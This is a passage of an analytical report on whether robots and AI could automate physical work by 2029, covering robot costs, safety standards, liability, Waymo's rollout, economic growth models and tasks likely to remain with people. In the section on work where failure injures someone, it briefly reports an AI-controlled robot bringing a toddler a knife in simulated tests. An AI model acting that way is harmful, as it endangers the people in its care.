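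The $10,000 price is also unlikely by 2029. Todd assumes that costs fall by 20% each time production doubles, so a drop from $100,000 to $10,000 takes ten doublings, from 10,000 robots a year to about 10 million. Estimates of humanoid output at the end of 2029, if demand jumps two years earlier, range from 0.7 to 2.7 million a year. At that output, robots would cost about $17,000–26,000 under Todd's assumption, close to the $20,000 in the example. The 20% figure is uncertain because Todd reports cost declines of 5–40% per doubling in other industries. At 5%, ten doublings would reduce the cost only to about $60,000.

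Todd based the $10 for computing on the price of OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024. Steering a robot directly with GPT-6 Astra cost more than $2,000 per hour of movement in 2026. If that cost fell by a factor of three each year, it would take almost five years to reach $10. Making a robot hour cheap by 2029 therefore probably requires a smaller trained model that runs on a computer inside the robot.

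Todd's claim is about what robots will cost "eventually", so none of this contradicts it. But anyone who uses $1 an hour in a forecast for 2029 also needs to explain why robots would need no supervision by then.

### Setting up a workplace

The formula leaves out the cost of preparing a site. Someone has to connect the robot to the company's software, arrange the workspace, test everything and repeat some of this work when the product changes. The consulting firm BCG estimates that set-up and re-engineering make up about 75% of the total cost of owning a traditional robot.

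If that share applied to the $100,000 robot, set-up would cost three times as much as the robot's price, maintenance and power combined, or $18.30 per hour of running. The cost of a human-equivalent hour would rise from $27 to $82. BCG calculates that software which learns from data and simulations could cut set-up costs by up to half, and a cut of half would bring the total to about $55.

These figures are probably too high for the newest robots. BCG's 75% comes from machines that need custom fixtures and a lot of manual tuning, while the robot maker Almond taught its own robot a new factory job in four days. A company can also spread much of the set-up cost over many robots that do the same job. But a small firm that needs one robot for several changing jobs could easily spend more on set-up than on the robot.

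Preparing people also takes time. At a McKinsey panel at the CES technology show in 2026, Boston Dynamics' chief executive Robert Playter said companies often need two to three years to get used to robots before they buy more. Mikell Taylor, who directs robotics strategy at General Motors, said workers are often reluctant to hand tasks over and managers don't trust the technology. Taylor also thought much of the newer AI for robots was still far from ready for car plants, which need very predictable machines.

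Boston Dynamics had begun testing its robots with Hyundai, and Playter expected more advanced pilots in 2027 and factory deployment around 2028. Hyundai owns Boston Dynamics, which makes it an unusually willing customer. If another company received its first robots in 2028 and took two to three years to get comfortable with them, it would expand its fleet in 2030 or 2031. To expand before the end of 2029, it would have to receive them by the end of 2027.

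Companies that already use robots can adopt new ones faster, and some of their current robots could gain new skills through a software update. But experience doesn't guarantee that a new robot will stay in use, as Amazon's Blue Jay shows.

Amazon's Blue Jay combined three robotic workstations into one, with several arms that picked, stowed and sorted items. According to Greenawalt, Amazon took just over a year to develop it from concept to production, compared with three years or more for earlier systems, partly because engineers tried dozens of prototypes in simulation. In October 2025 it was in testing at a site in South Carolina and could handle about 75% of the types of items Amazon stores. Amazon shelved it in January 2026 and moved staff to other projects, according to Business Insider reporting summarized in TechRepublic's *Amazon Shelves Blue Jay Warehouse Robot Months After Its Debut*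 (2026).

Amazon didn't give a reason in its public update on Blue Jay. The range of items Blue Jay could handle probably isn't the whole explanation, because Amazon's Vulcan arm also handles about 75% of items. AI and simulation helped Amazon build the system quickly but didn't ensure that it was worth keeping.

### Safety rules for robots near people

When someone cuts the power to an ordinary robot arm, its brakes lock and it stays where it is, but a walking robot may fall on the person who cut the power. Existing safety standards don't deal with this well. BSI, the British standards body, says that the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, the one for industrial robots doesn't cover the risks of moving around, and the one for service robots doesn't cover industrial sites.

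A new standard, ISO 25785-1, should fill part of the gap by setting requirements for industrial robots, legged or wheeled, that would become unstable without power. In mid-2026 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) listed it as a committee draft, an early version that the responsible committee was still reviewing. The next draft and the final version each need approval from at least 75% of the national bodies that vote (ISO, 2026). *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a component maker that takes part in the work, gives a three-year timeline starting in July 2025, which points to publication around mid-2028.

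Even then, the standard will apply only to workplaces that keep the public out or restrict their access, not to homes or shops. It also covers only the robot itself. A second part will follow on fitting such robots into a particular workplace.

Companies can already use humanoids behind fences without waiting for the standard, and some plan to use them without fences. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, published in October 2026, Koetsier expects humanoids from makers including Agility Robotics, Boston Dynamics and 1X to start working without fences within 18 months, or by about April 2028. If the makers keep to that schedule, their first customers will have to judge the robots' safety before the standard is finished.

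In the European Union, makers also have to follow binding rules. The Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). Its final text, published by the Council of the European Union, contains several requirements that affect robots:

- A machine must be stable enough not to fall over, and its emergency stop must work quickly without creating additional risks. A two-legged robot may therefore have to kneel or sit down before its motors switch off.
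- An autonomous mobile machine must stay in an enclosed zone or be able to detect people, pets and obstacles. Some machines will have to do both, depending on the risks.
- Where relevant, a remote supervisor must be able to see the machine, stop or start it, and move it to safety. The machine must not be able to run when this function is off.

The last requirement affects the cost formula. The regulation describes the supervision as "non permanent", so one person could look after many robots, but a company in the EU can't always do without a supervisor. The supervisor also can't use the supervision controls to steer a robot through a difficult task, so a company would need a separate remote-control system for that.

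The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023) requires a further assessment by an outside body if a machine-learning system whose behaviour can change performs a safety function. Makers can probably avoid this for most of the robot's software by using conventional sensors and fixed limits on speed and force for safety, and letting the AI choose movements only within those limits.

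The EU hasn't finished writing its rules. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that, under a 2026 amendment, the European Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and that these must apply by 2 August 2028. A company that designs a robot in 2027 may have to revise the design a year later.

China, where most humanoids come from, is also still writing its rules. A draft plan in August proposed at least 100 standards for humanoids by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). 周 and 张 (2026) report in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* that on 2 December the government announced a consultation on nine planned mandatory standards, including ones on mechanical and electrical safety. A standard on ethics would require robots to keep reminding people that they are machines and to get the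 user's confirmation before intimate physical contact, which could affect robots that wash or lift patients.

Such rules can also speed up adoption. A hospital that can't test a robot's safety itself may be more willing to buy one that has passed a recognized test.

### Liability and trust

Unfinished standards make it harder to know who will pay if a robot hurts someone. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises machine makers in the EU to do their own risk assessments until harmonised standards appear. To limit their liability, makers also have to consider the latest science and technology, which keep changing in robotics.

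Buyers can become liable too. *EU Machinery Regulation*, by the testing and certification company Nemko, explains that anyone who modifies a machine in a way its maker didn't foresee, and so creates a new hazard, takes on the maker's legal duties, including a full safety assessment. Fitting a much stronger gripper could count as such a change. So could retraining the robot for a new job, if that made the arm move faster or reach into new places. Small employers may prefer to rent robots from a company that accepts this risk, although the rent would then include the cost of insurance.

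People also have to feel safe around the machines. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most focused on physical safety. Fewer dealt with ethics and social effects, even though trust and data protection also affect whether people consider a robot safe. A home robot that rarely injures anyone could still sell badly because families don't want its cameras in their bedrooms.

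### What driverless cars suggest

Driverless cars are the best historical comparison because they are autonomous robots that do paid work among the public. Waymo, the largest American service, began as a Google project in 2009, according to Human Progress' *Waymo has doubled its weekly paid robotaxi trips since May*. The table's ride numbers for 2024 to 2026 come from that page, Oh's *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*, and InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. The number of cities in September comes from Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026), and the freeway dates come from Popa's *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (2026).

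| Date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| 2009 | Google starts the project |
| May 2024 | 50,000 paid rides a week |
| August 2024 | 100,000 paid rides a week |
| April 2025 | 250,000 paid rides a week |
| November 2025 | Waymo opens freeway rides to the public |
| March 2026 | 500,000 paid rides a week in about 10 cities |
| May 2026 | Waymo stops freeway rides after cars enter construction zones |
| July 2026 | Freeway rides resume |
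| September 2026 | Service in 14 cities |
| November 2026 | California bars Waymo from freeways |

Waymo took about 15 years to reach 50,000 rides a week and 22 months to multiply that by ten. A forecast based on the first 15 years would have missed the boom, while extending the boom would have predicted more than a million rides a week by November 2026. Waymo still reported "more than half a million" that month, and its official figure hadn't risen since March, according to FutureSearch. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) counts about 357,000 rides a week in California alone in September, 50% more than a year earlier, so the true total has probably grown somewhat.

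Even after the boom, Waymo's share of US driving is tiny. Its cars had driven 270 million miles autonomously by September 2026, according to Waymo (2026), while Americans drive more than 3 trillion miles a year. Even if Waymo had driven all 270 million miles in 2026 and then doubled its mileage in each of the next three years, it would account for less than 0.1% of US driving in 2029.

The freeway ban shows how rare situations can limit the use of a mature robot. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction area near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. California's regulator had already restricted Waymo after similar incidents in May, and Waymo had updated its software. The new ban took effect on 11 November, and Waymo then paused freeway rides in every city it serves.

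A fault in shared software can also affect a whole fleet at once. Waymo's recall after the incidents in May covered 3,871 vehicles, close to the roughly 4,000 that the investment research site Sacra counted in November. A factory whose robots all use the same model could similarly lose all of them for weeks.

In Waymo's California data, cars stopped for remote help about four times per 100 rides between July and September. If each stop took two minutes of a person's time, each ride would need about five seconds of help on average. This is far less supervision than one person for every ten robots, so supervision could become a very small part of the cost of a robot hour once robots are reliable enough.

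However, 47.9% of the miles had no rider on board. A robot that spends half its time waiting or moving between jobs would likewise cost twice as much per useful hour as one that is always working.

The comparison with self-driving cars is too pessimistic for some robots. A car moving at high speed can kill someone before anyone can react, while a robot folding towels can usually stop when something goes wrong. Factories and warehouses can keep people away from the machine, and they don't need a regulator's permission for each new city. Waymo also spent most of its first 15 years without the large AI models that robot developers can now build on.

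For other robots, it is too optimistic. Driving is mostly one task, on roads with shared rules and markings, and a car succeeds largely by avoiding contact. A home robot has to handle objects all day, and every home is different. Waymo also started with working cars, whereas robot makers are still trying to build hands that last. Erikk Cass of iMerit, a company that prepares training data, told Koetsier that humanoids are about a decade behind driverless cars in the systems they need to learn from unexpected failures. Cass's company would benefit if robot makers spent more on such systems, but Waymo's trouble with construction zones shows that they are needed.

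## Calculating how much the remaining human work would slow the economy

If robots spread as slowly as driverless cars have, AI could take over most desk work years before robots do most physical work. The economy would then have almost unlimited accounting and software, but about as much plumbing and nursing as before. Its growth would depend on how well the plentiful work can replace the scarce work.

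In an analysis for Epoch AI, Barnett contrasts two industries that machines transformed. Farming once made up most of many countries' output, but its share shrank as it became more productive, and it is now only 1–2% of US gross domestic product (GDP). People who have enough to eat don't buy ten times as much food when it gets cheaper, so better farming now adds little to the economy. In Britain during the Industrial Revolution, by contrast, powered looms and spinning machines made cloth much cheaper to produce, and the textile industry grew into a key part of the economy.

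### The production function

The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), measures how easily one kind of work can replace another. If desk work becomes 1% cheaper relative to physical work, businesses use about σ% more of it relative to physical work. As desk work gets cheaper, its share of spending falls if σ is below 1, as happened with farming, and rises if σ is above 1, as happened with textiles.

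Barnett uses a standard formula for total output, Y:

Y = A[αR^ρ + (1 − α)N^ρ]^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

R is the amount of remote work, N is the amount of all other work, and A is general productivity. The weight α measures how important remote work is. Barnett sets it at 0.34, his estimate of the share of US job tasks that people could do remotely. Remote jobs pay more than average, so a weight based on wages would be higher.

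His cautious case uses σ = 0.5 and can be worked out by hand:

1. Set Y, A, R and N to 1 at the start. With σ = 0.5, ρ is −1, and the formula becomes Y = 1 ÷ (0.34/R + 0.66/N).
2. AI multiplies remote work by 1,000, so 0.34/R shrinks to 0.0003.
3. Half of the displaced remote workers, or 17% of the workforce, move to other jobs. N rises from 0.66 to 0.83 of the workforce, which is 1.26 times its old level.
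4. Output is 1 ÷ (0.0003 + 0.66/1.26), or about 1.9 times its old level.

If nobody changed jobs, output would rise only 1.5-fold, so much of the gain comes from former office workers doing physical jobs. Doubling output over a decade would still mean growth of about 7% a year.

With σ = 10, the same calculation gives about a 31-fold rise in output if AI multiplies remote work by 100, and about a 300-fold rise if AI multiplies it by 1,000. Barnett considers a high σ more likely and thinks a tenfold rise in output is probable.

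### Evidence for a high σ

Barnett's main evidence comes from the pandemic. Roughly a third of US workers switched to remote work in 2020, yet GDP fell by only about 9% between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, partly because millions of people stopped working. Barnett argues that output should have fallen much further if remote work were a poor replacement for in-person work. Fitting the formula to US data gives σ = 12.9, though he warns readers to take the exact number with "a huge grain of salt".

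However, most people who went remote, such as accountants, did the same tasks in a different place and didn't replace any physical work. Shops, hospitals and power stations still needed people on site, so the pandemic was hardly a test of what happens when that work becomes scarce. Government aid also supported spending. As Barnett acknowledges, GDP may not reflect a loss of quality, for example when a video call replaces a visit to a doctor.

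Barnett also considers another explanation, that far more than a third of work could have been done remotely all along. He says this wouldn't change his conclusion, because AI could then automate more of the economy. That is only partly right. If 60% of work could be done remotely, σ were 0.5 and half of the displaced workers moved, output could rise about 4.4-fold, which is much more than 1.9-fold but less than half of the tenfold rise he expects.

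His other evidence comes from studies of skilled and unskilled labour. A review of 682 estimates found that most put σ between 1 and 3, and that journals had favoured low estimates, so the true value was probably closer to 4. However, skilled work and remote work are different categories. Surgeons are highly skilled but have to be in the room, while many call-centre workers have no degree but could work from home.

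Both kinds of evidence also come from fairly small changes, whereas Barnett multiplies remote work by 100 to 1,000. A hospital can replace some check-ups with video calls, but no number of video calls can replace an operation. So σ could be high at first and fall as the easy replacements run out.

The formula keeps σ constant, which produces an absurd result at σ = 10. If remote work grew 100-fold and all other work stopped, output would still be about 30 times its present level, even though nobody would be growing food or repairing power lines. A σ of 10 might describe the first small changes, but not a 100-fold increase in remote work.

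### Weak links

Barnett calls 0.5 a pessimistic lower bound, based on how easily people replace food with other goods. Some economists use lower values, such as the σ = 0.3 between tasks in Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). The paper describes tasks as weak links, because unlimited output of some tasks doesn't help much while others remain scarce.

Suppose AI can do unlimited amounts of the work that makes up a share c of GDP, and nobody changes jobs. In Jones and Tonetti's model, output then rises by a factor of (1/(1 − c))^(σ/(1 − σ)). Software is about 2% of US GDP, so unlimited software would add only 2% to output at σ = 0.5, and less at 0.3. Jones and Tonetti assume that all the work a person could do at a computer makes up a third of GDP. Automating it without limit would raise output by less than a fifth at σ = 0.3. About half the gap between this result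 and Barnett's 1.9 times comes from the lower σ, and the rest comes from assuming that nobody changes jobs.

They give two reasons for such a low value. First, studies of how easily machines replace workers almost always find a σ below 1, and one review of them puts the average at 0.3. Those studies include the effect of machines taking over new tasks, so σ between fixed tasks should be lower still. Second, computers have so far followed the pattern of farming. Their share of US business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously.

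This is better evidence than the pandemic, because it covers a huge increase in one input over several decades. But most of those computers were tools that needed someone to use them. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that AI is starting to act as a digital worker, at least in software engineering, and that the model doesn't account for such workers. A digital worker can remove the need for a person at the keyboard, but it still can't do physical work such as fitting a pipe.

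### Intelligence saturation

*(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) applies a similar argument directly to physical work. Kording, a neuroscientist, and Marinescu, a labour economist, spent a year trying to understand why their fields disagree about AI, according to Transformer's *The key detail everyone’s getting wrong about AI and the economy*.

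They divide production into a physical part, the work of changing the world, and an intelligence part, the work of deciding how to change it well. A smarter controller can make a car factory waste less metal, but once the waste is gone, more intelligence can't get more cars out of the same machines. They call this intelligence saturation. If the physical part stays fixed and σ is below 1, output levels off however much AI people add.

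Teaching is one of their examples. AI could write excellent lessons, but many children also need a teacher in the room. During the pandemic, school districts that taught online had significantly worse results than others, and GDP figures largely don't measure that loss.

Kording and Marinescu use σ = 0.6 between the two parts. Nobody has measured it directly, so they take the value from studies of machines and workers in US manufacturing. The table shows the results of Barnett's calculation for different values of σ, with 34% remote work and half of the displaced workers moving.

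| σ | Where the value comes from | Output with 100 times the remote work | Output with 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Jones and Tonetti | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.5 | Barnett's cautious case | 1.9 times | 1.9 times |
| 0.6 | Kording and Marinescu | 2.3 times | 2.3 times |
| 1 | Dividing line | 5.6 times | 12 times |
| 4 | Skilled and unskilled labour | 26 times | 240 times |
| 10 | Barnett's optimistic case | 31 times | 300 times |

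When σ is well below 1, going from 100 to 1,000 times as much remote work barely changes the size of the economy, but when σ is above 1, the size depends heavily on the amount of AI. The evidence that σ is below 1 is stronger for changes this large, so automating desk work alone seems more likely to double the economy than to multiply it by ten.

The same model's result about wages is less certain. In its main scenario, wages rise and then fall as displaced desk workers crowd into physical jobs. But Kording and Marinescu chose some of the inputs to illustrate this pattern. When they give physical work a larger weight in the economy, wages rise throughout. If the amount of AI doubles every six months, wages rise and then level off.

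The model shows why robots matter so much. Kording and Marinescu report that the price of using AI for a given task halves about every six months. The average price of an industrial robot, adjusted for inflation, fell from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, halving roughly every 13 years. If both trends continued, tasks done by AI would keep getting cheaper, while physical work, the scarce part of the economy, would hardly change in price.

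### How quickly growth could speed up

Jones and Tonetti also simulate a feedback loop in which automation speeds up research and research speeds up automation. In one version, machines keep improving at the average pace of US business since 1950, and income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be with constant growth. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people always have to do some of the essential tasks. Infinite income is impossible, so that result means only that the model no longer applies to a real economy.

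Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports a 2040 growth rate of 13% in Jones's fastest scenario but forecasts at least 30%, because automation could happen earlier than Jones assumes. Much of this disagreement is about when machines will be able to do the remaining tasks, and the production function can't be used to predict that.

Coey also objects that in the model, new ideas improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would concentrate on the tasks that hold everything else back. If desk work became almost free, a machine that could do plumbing would be extremely valuable, and money and researchers would move into robotics. This is a good reason to expect a shorter delay than estimates from past data, but testing robot hands for wear and building factories would still take time.

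*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that growth will accelerate only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links. We can calculate the effect of removing more of them.

### What robots would add

Suppose people still do a share s of all tasks, and every task has equal weight. Everyone moves into the human tasks, so each of these gets 1/s times as many workers as before. Machines do all the other tasks in unlimited amounts. When σ is below 1, the automated tasks drop out of the formula, and the most that output can reach, as a multiple of its present level, is:

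s^(1/ρ − 1)

At σ = 0.5, this equals 1/s². One factor of 1/s comes from ending the shortage of everything else, and the other comes from the extra workers in each human task.

| Share left to people | Nobody moves, σ = 0.5 | Everyone moves, σ = 0.5 | Everyone moves, σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 1.5 times | 2.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 0.33 | 3 times | 9 times | 4.9 times |
| 0.10 | 10 times | 100 times | 27 times |

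The first row describes an economy where AI does all remote work and robots do nothing. Robots have to do half of the other tasks to reach the second row, and about 85% of them to reach the third.

By the George Washington University count of US working hours, people would keep 51% of hours if machines did only the purely digital work, and the cap at σ = 0.5 would be 3.8 times present output. If machines also did the work that involves sensing or moving around but not handling objects, the cap would be 7.6 times present output. Adding all handling in predictable workspaces would raise it to about 25 times. That last step covers only 16% of hours but more than triples the cap, because the people it frees move into a much smaller set of remaining tasks.

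These are limits on what could eventually happen, assuming enough robots. A new robot skill raises the limit immediately, but output rises only as robots become available. In the fast production case, humanoids could do the work of about 2.5 million full-time workers at the end of 2029. Even if all of them did the scarcest work in the United States, they would add only 1.6% to a workforce of 160 million, and output would rise by about the same percentage.

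### Machines, energy and materials

The real cap is lower than the formula gives, because people and robots aren't the only scarce inputs. If three times as many people worked in construction, they would need far more cranes, vans and cement, and the new workers would need training. If s is 0.33 and everyone who moves into these jobs is half as productive as the people already doing them, because of poor equipment or lack of experience, the cap falls from about 9 times to about 6.

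A fixed supply of materials would limit output even more. If energy and raw materials had a weight of 10% in the production function and their supply couldn't grow, then at σ = 0.5 output could never exceed ten times its present level, even if robots did every task. With s = 0.1, the cap would fall from 100 times its present level to about 9 times. In reality, supplies would grow because robots could also dig mines and build power stations, but this would take time.

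Digital work is limited too. Barnett estimates that ten billion digital workers running continuously would need the equivalent of about 250 million H100s, an AI chip that NVIDIA introduced in 2022. Each chip uses up to 700 watts, so together they could use about 175 gigawatts, more than a third of average US electricity consumption. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the true figure should be lower.

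### Work that growth doesn't depend on

The cap formula assumes that any human task could slow the economy. Restrepo (2025) argues in *We Won't be Missed* that some tasks can't. Restrepo is an economist at Yale and a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

Restrepo separates bottleneck work from supplementary work. Output can't keep growing unless the supply of bottleneck work keeps growing or that work becomes ever more valuable. His examples include producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure and delivering goods. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed level without stopping growth or rising excessively in price. He suggests that arts and crafts, hospitality and customer support might be supplementary.

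In his model, AI can eventually do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power. As computing power grows, machines take over all the bottleneck work, because a fixed number of people could never keep up with the rest of the economy. Output then grows as fast as computing power. People can still earn wages, but never more than it would cost a machine to do the same work, so their share of total income shrinks towards zero.

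This changes which tasks count in s. If people still preferred human waiters and musicians, even many such jobs might not limit growth. However, much of the work on Restrepo's list of bottlenecks is physical, and he assumes that computers will be able to control machines that do it. For physical tasks, his "computing power" includes the energy needed to do them. The model therefore describes what happens after robots have removed the physical limit, and doesn't predict whether they will do so by 2029 or much later.

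In *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) agree that machines might not need to do every task for growth to continue without limit, but point out that rare minerals, space and energy could still limit growth. They also expect a slow transition if AI stays more expensive than people for many tasks. They cite a 2024 study of tasks that computer vision could already do, which estimated that people would remain cheaper for decades in many cases, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

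### AI that directs human workers

AI could also increase physical output by helping people do the work better. Forethought expects this to happen before robots take over the work, because it needs only the phones and cameras people already have. A worker could wear a camera and microphone while AI watches the job and gives advice. AI could study recordings from a whole factory to find wasted steps, or keep track of everyone on a building site and change the schedule when a delivery is late. Amateurs already do a simple version of this when they repair a pipe with advice from Claude.

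Forethought roughly estimates that physical output could rise about tenfold:

- Better-guided workers could double output, since the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average.
- Better-run organisations could triple it, since top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm.
- People who move from desk jobs to manual work could double it again.

Multiplying these gives 12, which Forethought rounds down to 10. That is probably much too high for the next few years. The first two gains overlap, since top firms are productive partly because they employ better workers. Top firms may also have better machines, which advice can't supply. The third gain is already in the cap formula, which moves everyone into the remaining human tasks, so combining the two estimates would count it twice.

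Workers may also refuse to wear cameras all day, and some will resent taking instructions from a machine. Forethought acknowledges that the speed would depend on regulation and how well people adapt.

But even a small gain in the productivity of human physical work could matter more than robots by the end of 2029. Physical work takes up about 35% of US working hours, equivalent to 56 million full-time workers. If AI made those hours 10% more productive, the effect would equal adding 5.6 million workers, more than twice the number whose work the world's humanoid robots could do in the fast case.

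## Finding the work that capable robots would still leave to people

A robot that could do most manual tasks for less than a worker costs still wouldn't bring full automation, which covers every task. People would probably keep some work in changing surroundings, in jobs where a mistake can injure someone, in occupations the law reserves for licensed people, and in services customers want from a human.

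Better robots would directly reduce the work left to people in changing or dangerous settings, because people mostly keep that work by being more capable and reliable than robots. Work reserved for people by law or preference also depends on what people choose. A state can require a human electrician even if robots wire houses perfectly, and parents can turn down a flawless robot nanny.

Full automation concerns what machines can do, so a law that reserves a job for people doesn't rule it out. Customers' preferences for human workers are harder to classify. A robot can clean a kitchen, but it can't provide the human company that a lonely customer may also be paying for. The AI Impacts survey excludes such work from its questions. If it were included, full automation would be impossible, however good robots became.

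Workers think barriers of this kind are common. In 2025 SHRM, a US association for human resources staff, asked workers to imagine a technology that could do their whole job, and then asked whether real-world barriers would still prevent automation. SHRM's *Automation, Generative AI, and Job Displacement Risk in U.S. Employment* estimated from the answers that 63% of jobs had such a barrier. A later SHRM survey (2026) put the share at 60%, ranging from 78% for computer and mathematical jobs to 50% for food preparation and serving.

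These figures may be too high, because workers have reason to hope they are irreplaceable. One barrier they could choose was that human labour is cheaper, and a cheap robot would remove that barrier. But the range suggests that robots could face less resistance in kitchens than software does in offices.

### Places that differ every time

About 13.6 million Americans, or 8% of workers, worked in construction, extraction, installation, maintenance and repair in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages*. Handling objects in variable surroundings takes up nearly a fifth of US working time, a larger share, because people in many other jobs do it too.

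A plumber looking for a leak in a hundred-year-old house may find three kinds of pipe, a valve that won't turn and no drawing of what is behind the wall. Each of these problems may be rare, but old buildings have many different ones. If a robot can finish 90% of repair calls, a firm with 1,000 calls a month still needs people for 100 of them. If the firm can't tell in advance which calls the robot will fail, it has to send a plumber afterward, perhaps when the robot has already opened the wall.

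To take over this work, robots would need to apply their skills to unfamiliar fittings, work by touch where cameras can't see, and recognise early when they can't do a job. A plumber could help remotely with some of the remaining cases, and so might look after many robots. That would remove most of the human hours, but the work still wouldn't be fully automated.

New buildings should be easier. *Rapid Construction Techniques* (Vernon, 2023) points out that a robot that cuts a board in the wrong place does much less harm than a car that hits a pedestrian. Human handlers can also correct construction robots' mistakes at first.

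### Work where failure injures someone

A robot holding a patient halfway between a bed and a chair can't safely stop when something goes wrong, and neither can one looking after a toddler near a road. About 20 million Americans, or 12% of workers, have jobs in healthcare or personal care, though only some of their tasks are this dangerous.

The best evidence so far comes from surgery. In July 2026 the Contextual Robotics Institute (2026) at the University of California San Diego announced that two humanoid robots had completed two operations in a preclinical trial, the stage before tests on patients. Surgeons steered the robots, so the trial tested the robots' hardware rather than their software. UC San Diego Today's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery* (2026) adds that the team had to recalibrate the robots several times, which made the operations much slower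 than with specialised surgical machines.

Other systems have worked autonomously, including SRT-H, which MedicalBrief reports succeeded on all eight gallbladders in a test on organs outside the body. That is weak evidence of reliability, because a robot that fails 30% of the time would still succeed eight times in a row about 6% of the time. Mewburn Ellis' *No Hands on Deck* describes a harder test, in which the Toumai robot removed a gallbladder from a pig, completing 88% of the steps on the first attempt and the rest with minimal correction. In eye surgery, a robot that uses AI to identify tissue and guide its arms during cataract operations has reached a first human trial, according to ESCRS's *A New Era in Cataract Surgery*.

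Surgeons would need far more evidence before they could leave a robot alone with a patient. Ruling out a rate of one serious failure per 1,000 operations would take about 3,000 consecutive operations without a serious failure. A hospital also needs each patient's consent and may have to wait months for complications to appear. epocrates, a medical reference service, says researchers also want rule changes, including new licensing routes, monitoring after a robot goes on sale, and trials that measure how staff and robots work together. Even with good results, surgeons might still be needed. A paper described in King's College London's *AI-powered surgical robots could transform surgery if regulatory gaps are closed* argues that surgeons should remain the main decision-makers.

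Lifting patients and looking after children are harder to test than an operation, because they have no fixed procedure. To lift patients, a robot would need a body that can't topple, a way to feel the patient's weight shift, and a safe way to put the patient down if a motor fails. To look after children, it would also need better judgement than the AI-controlled robot that brought a toddler a knife in simulated tests.

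### Work the law reserves for licensed people

According to the Bureau, 21.6% of US workers held a government licence in 2025. Licences are less common in most manual work than in medicine.

| Occupation group | Workers with a licence |
|---|---|
| Healthcare practitioners and technicians | 71.3% |
| Healthcare support | 33.4% |
| Personal care and service | 30.4% |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 18.8% |
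| Construction and extraction | 16.3% |
| Food preparation and serving | 7.1% |
| Building and grounds cleaning | 6.9% |

States almost never stop licensing an occupation. *What new data tell us about the growth of occupational licensure* (Cramer and Nunn, 2025) reports that from 1950 to 2020, a licensed occupation was still licensed a year later 99.9% of the time. At that rate, about 0.3% of licensed occupations would lose their licensing rules in three years. Capable robots would create new pressure for repeal, but relying on repeal by 2029 would be a poor plan.

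Licensing rules could still let robots do most of the work, however. Electricians need a licence in 35 states and Washington, D.C. If one licensed electrician could send out ten robots and check their work by video, the work would still require a licensed electrician, but far fewer hours of human labour. For that to happen, legislators or licensing boards would have to decide how many robots one person may supervise and who is responsible if the robots' work causes a house fire.

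Better machines can also lead to stricter laws. Five states restricted AI therapy chatbots in 2026, after Illinois and Nevada did so in 2025, and they mostly relied on their power to license mental health professionals, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026). These laws came after chatbots became good enough for millions of people to confide in. A robot that could care for elderly people might provoke a similar reaction.

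But states take different approaches. Utah, for example, allows therapy chatbots (Lopopolo, 2026, *U.S. states are all over the map on how to regulate AI*). It also has a programme for testing new uses of AI under state supervision, which the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes as a regulatory sandbox. A similar programme for robots could give legislators evidence before they change a licensing law.

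### Work that customers want from a person

Many objections to machines disappear as the machines improve. *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes Simon Friis and James Riley's survey of 2,357 US adults about 940 occupations. Respondents supported automating 30% of the occupations with current AI, and 58% if AI outperformed people at a lower cost.

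*Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) reports in its abstract that another 12% of occupations were off-limits because people considered automating them morally wrong. On a repugnance scale from 1 to 7, automating the work of childcare workers scored 5.86 and that of file clerks 2.17. Automating athletes' work scored 5.52, and faster robots would hardly change that score.

The 12% is a share of occupations, not of workers. It also measures what people say about AI in general rather than what they would pay. A parent who objects to robot childcare might accept it at a quarter of the price, or for an hour while making dinner. There is opposition outside the United States too. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) cites a 2018 study in which Japanese respondents opposed using AI to raise children or provide personal care.

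Customers' preference for human workers may already be weakening. It was a barrier to automation in about 47% of all jobs in SHRM's 2025 survey, and in about 38% a year later. Part of the drop could come from the survey adding company policy as a possible answer. Both figures also rely on workers' guesses about what their customers want.

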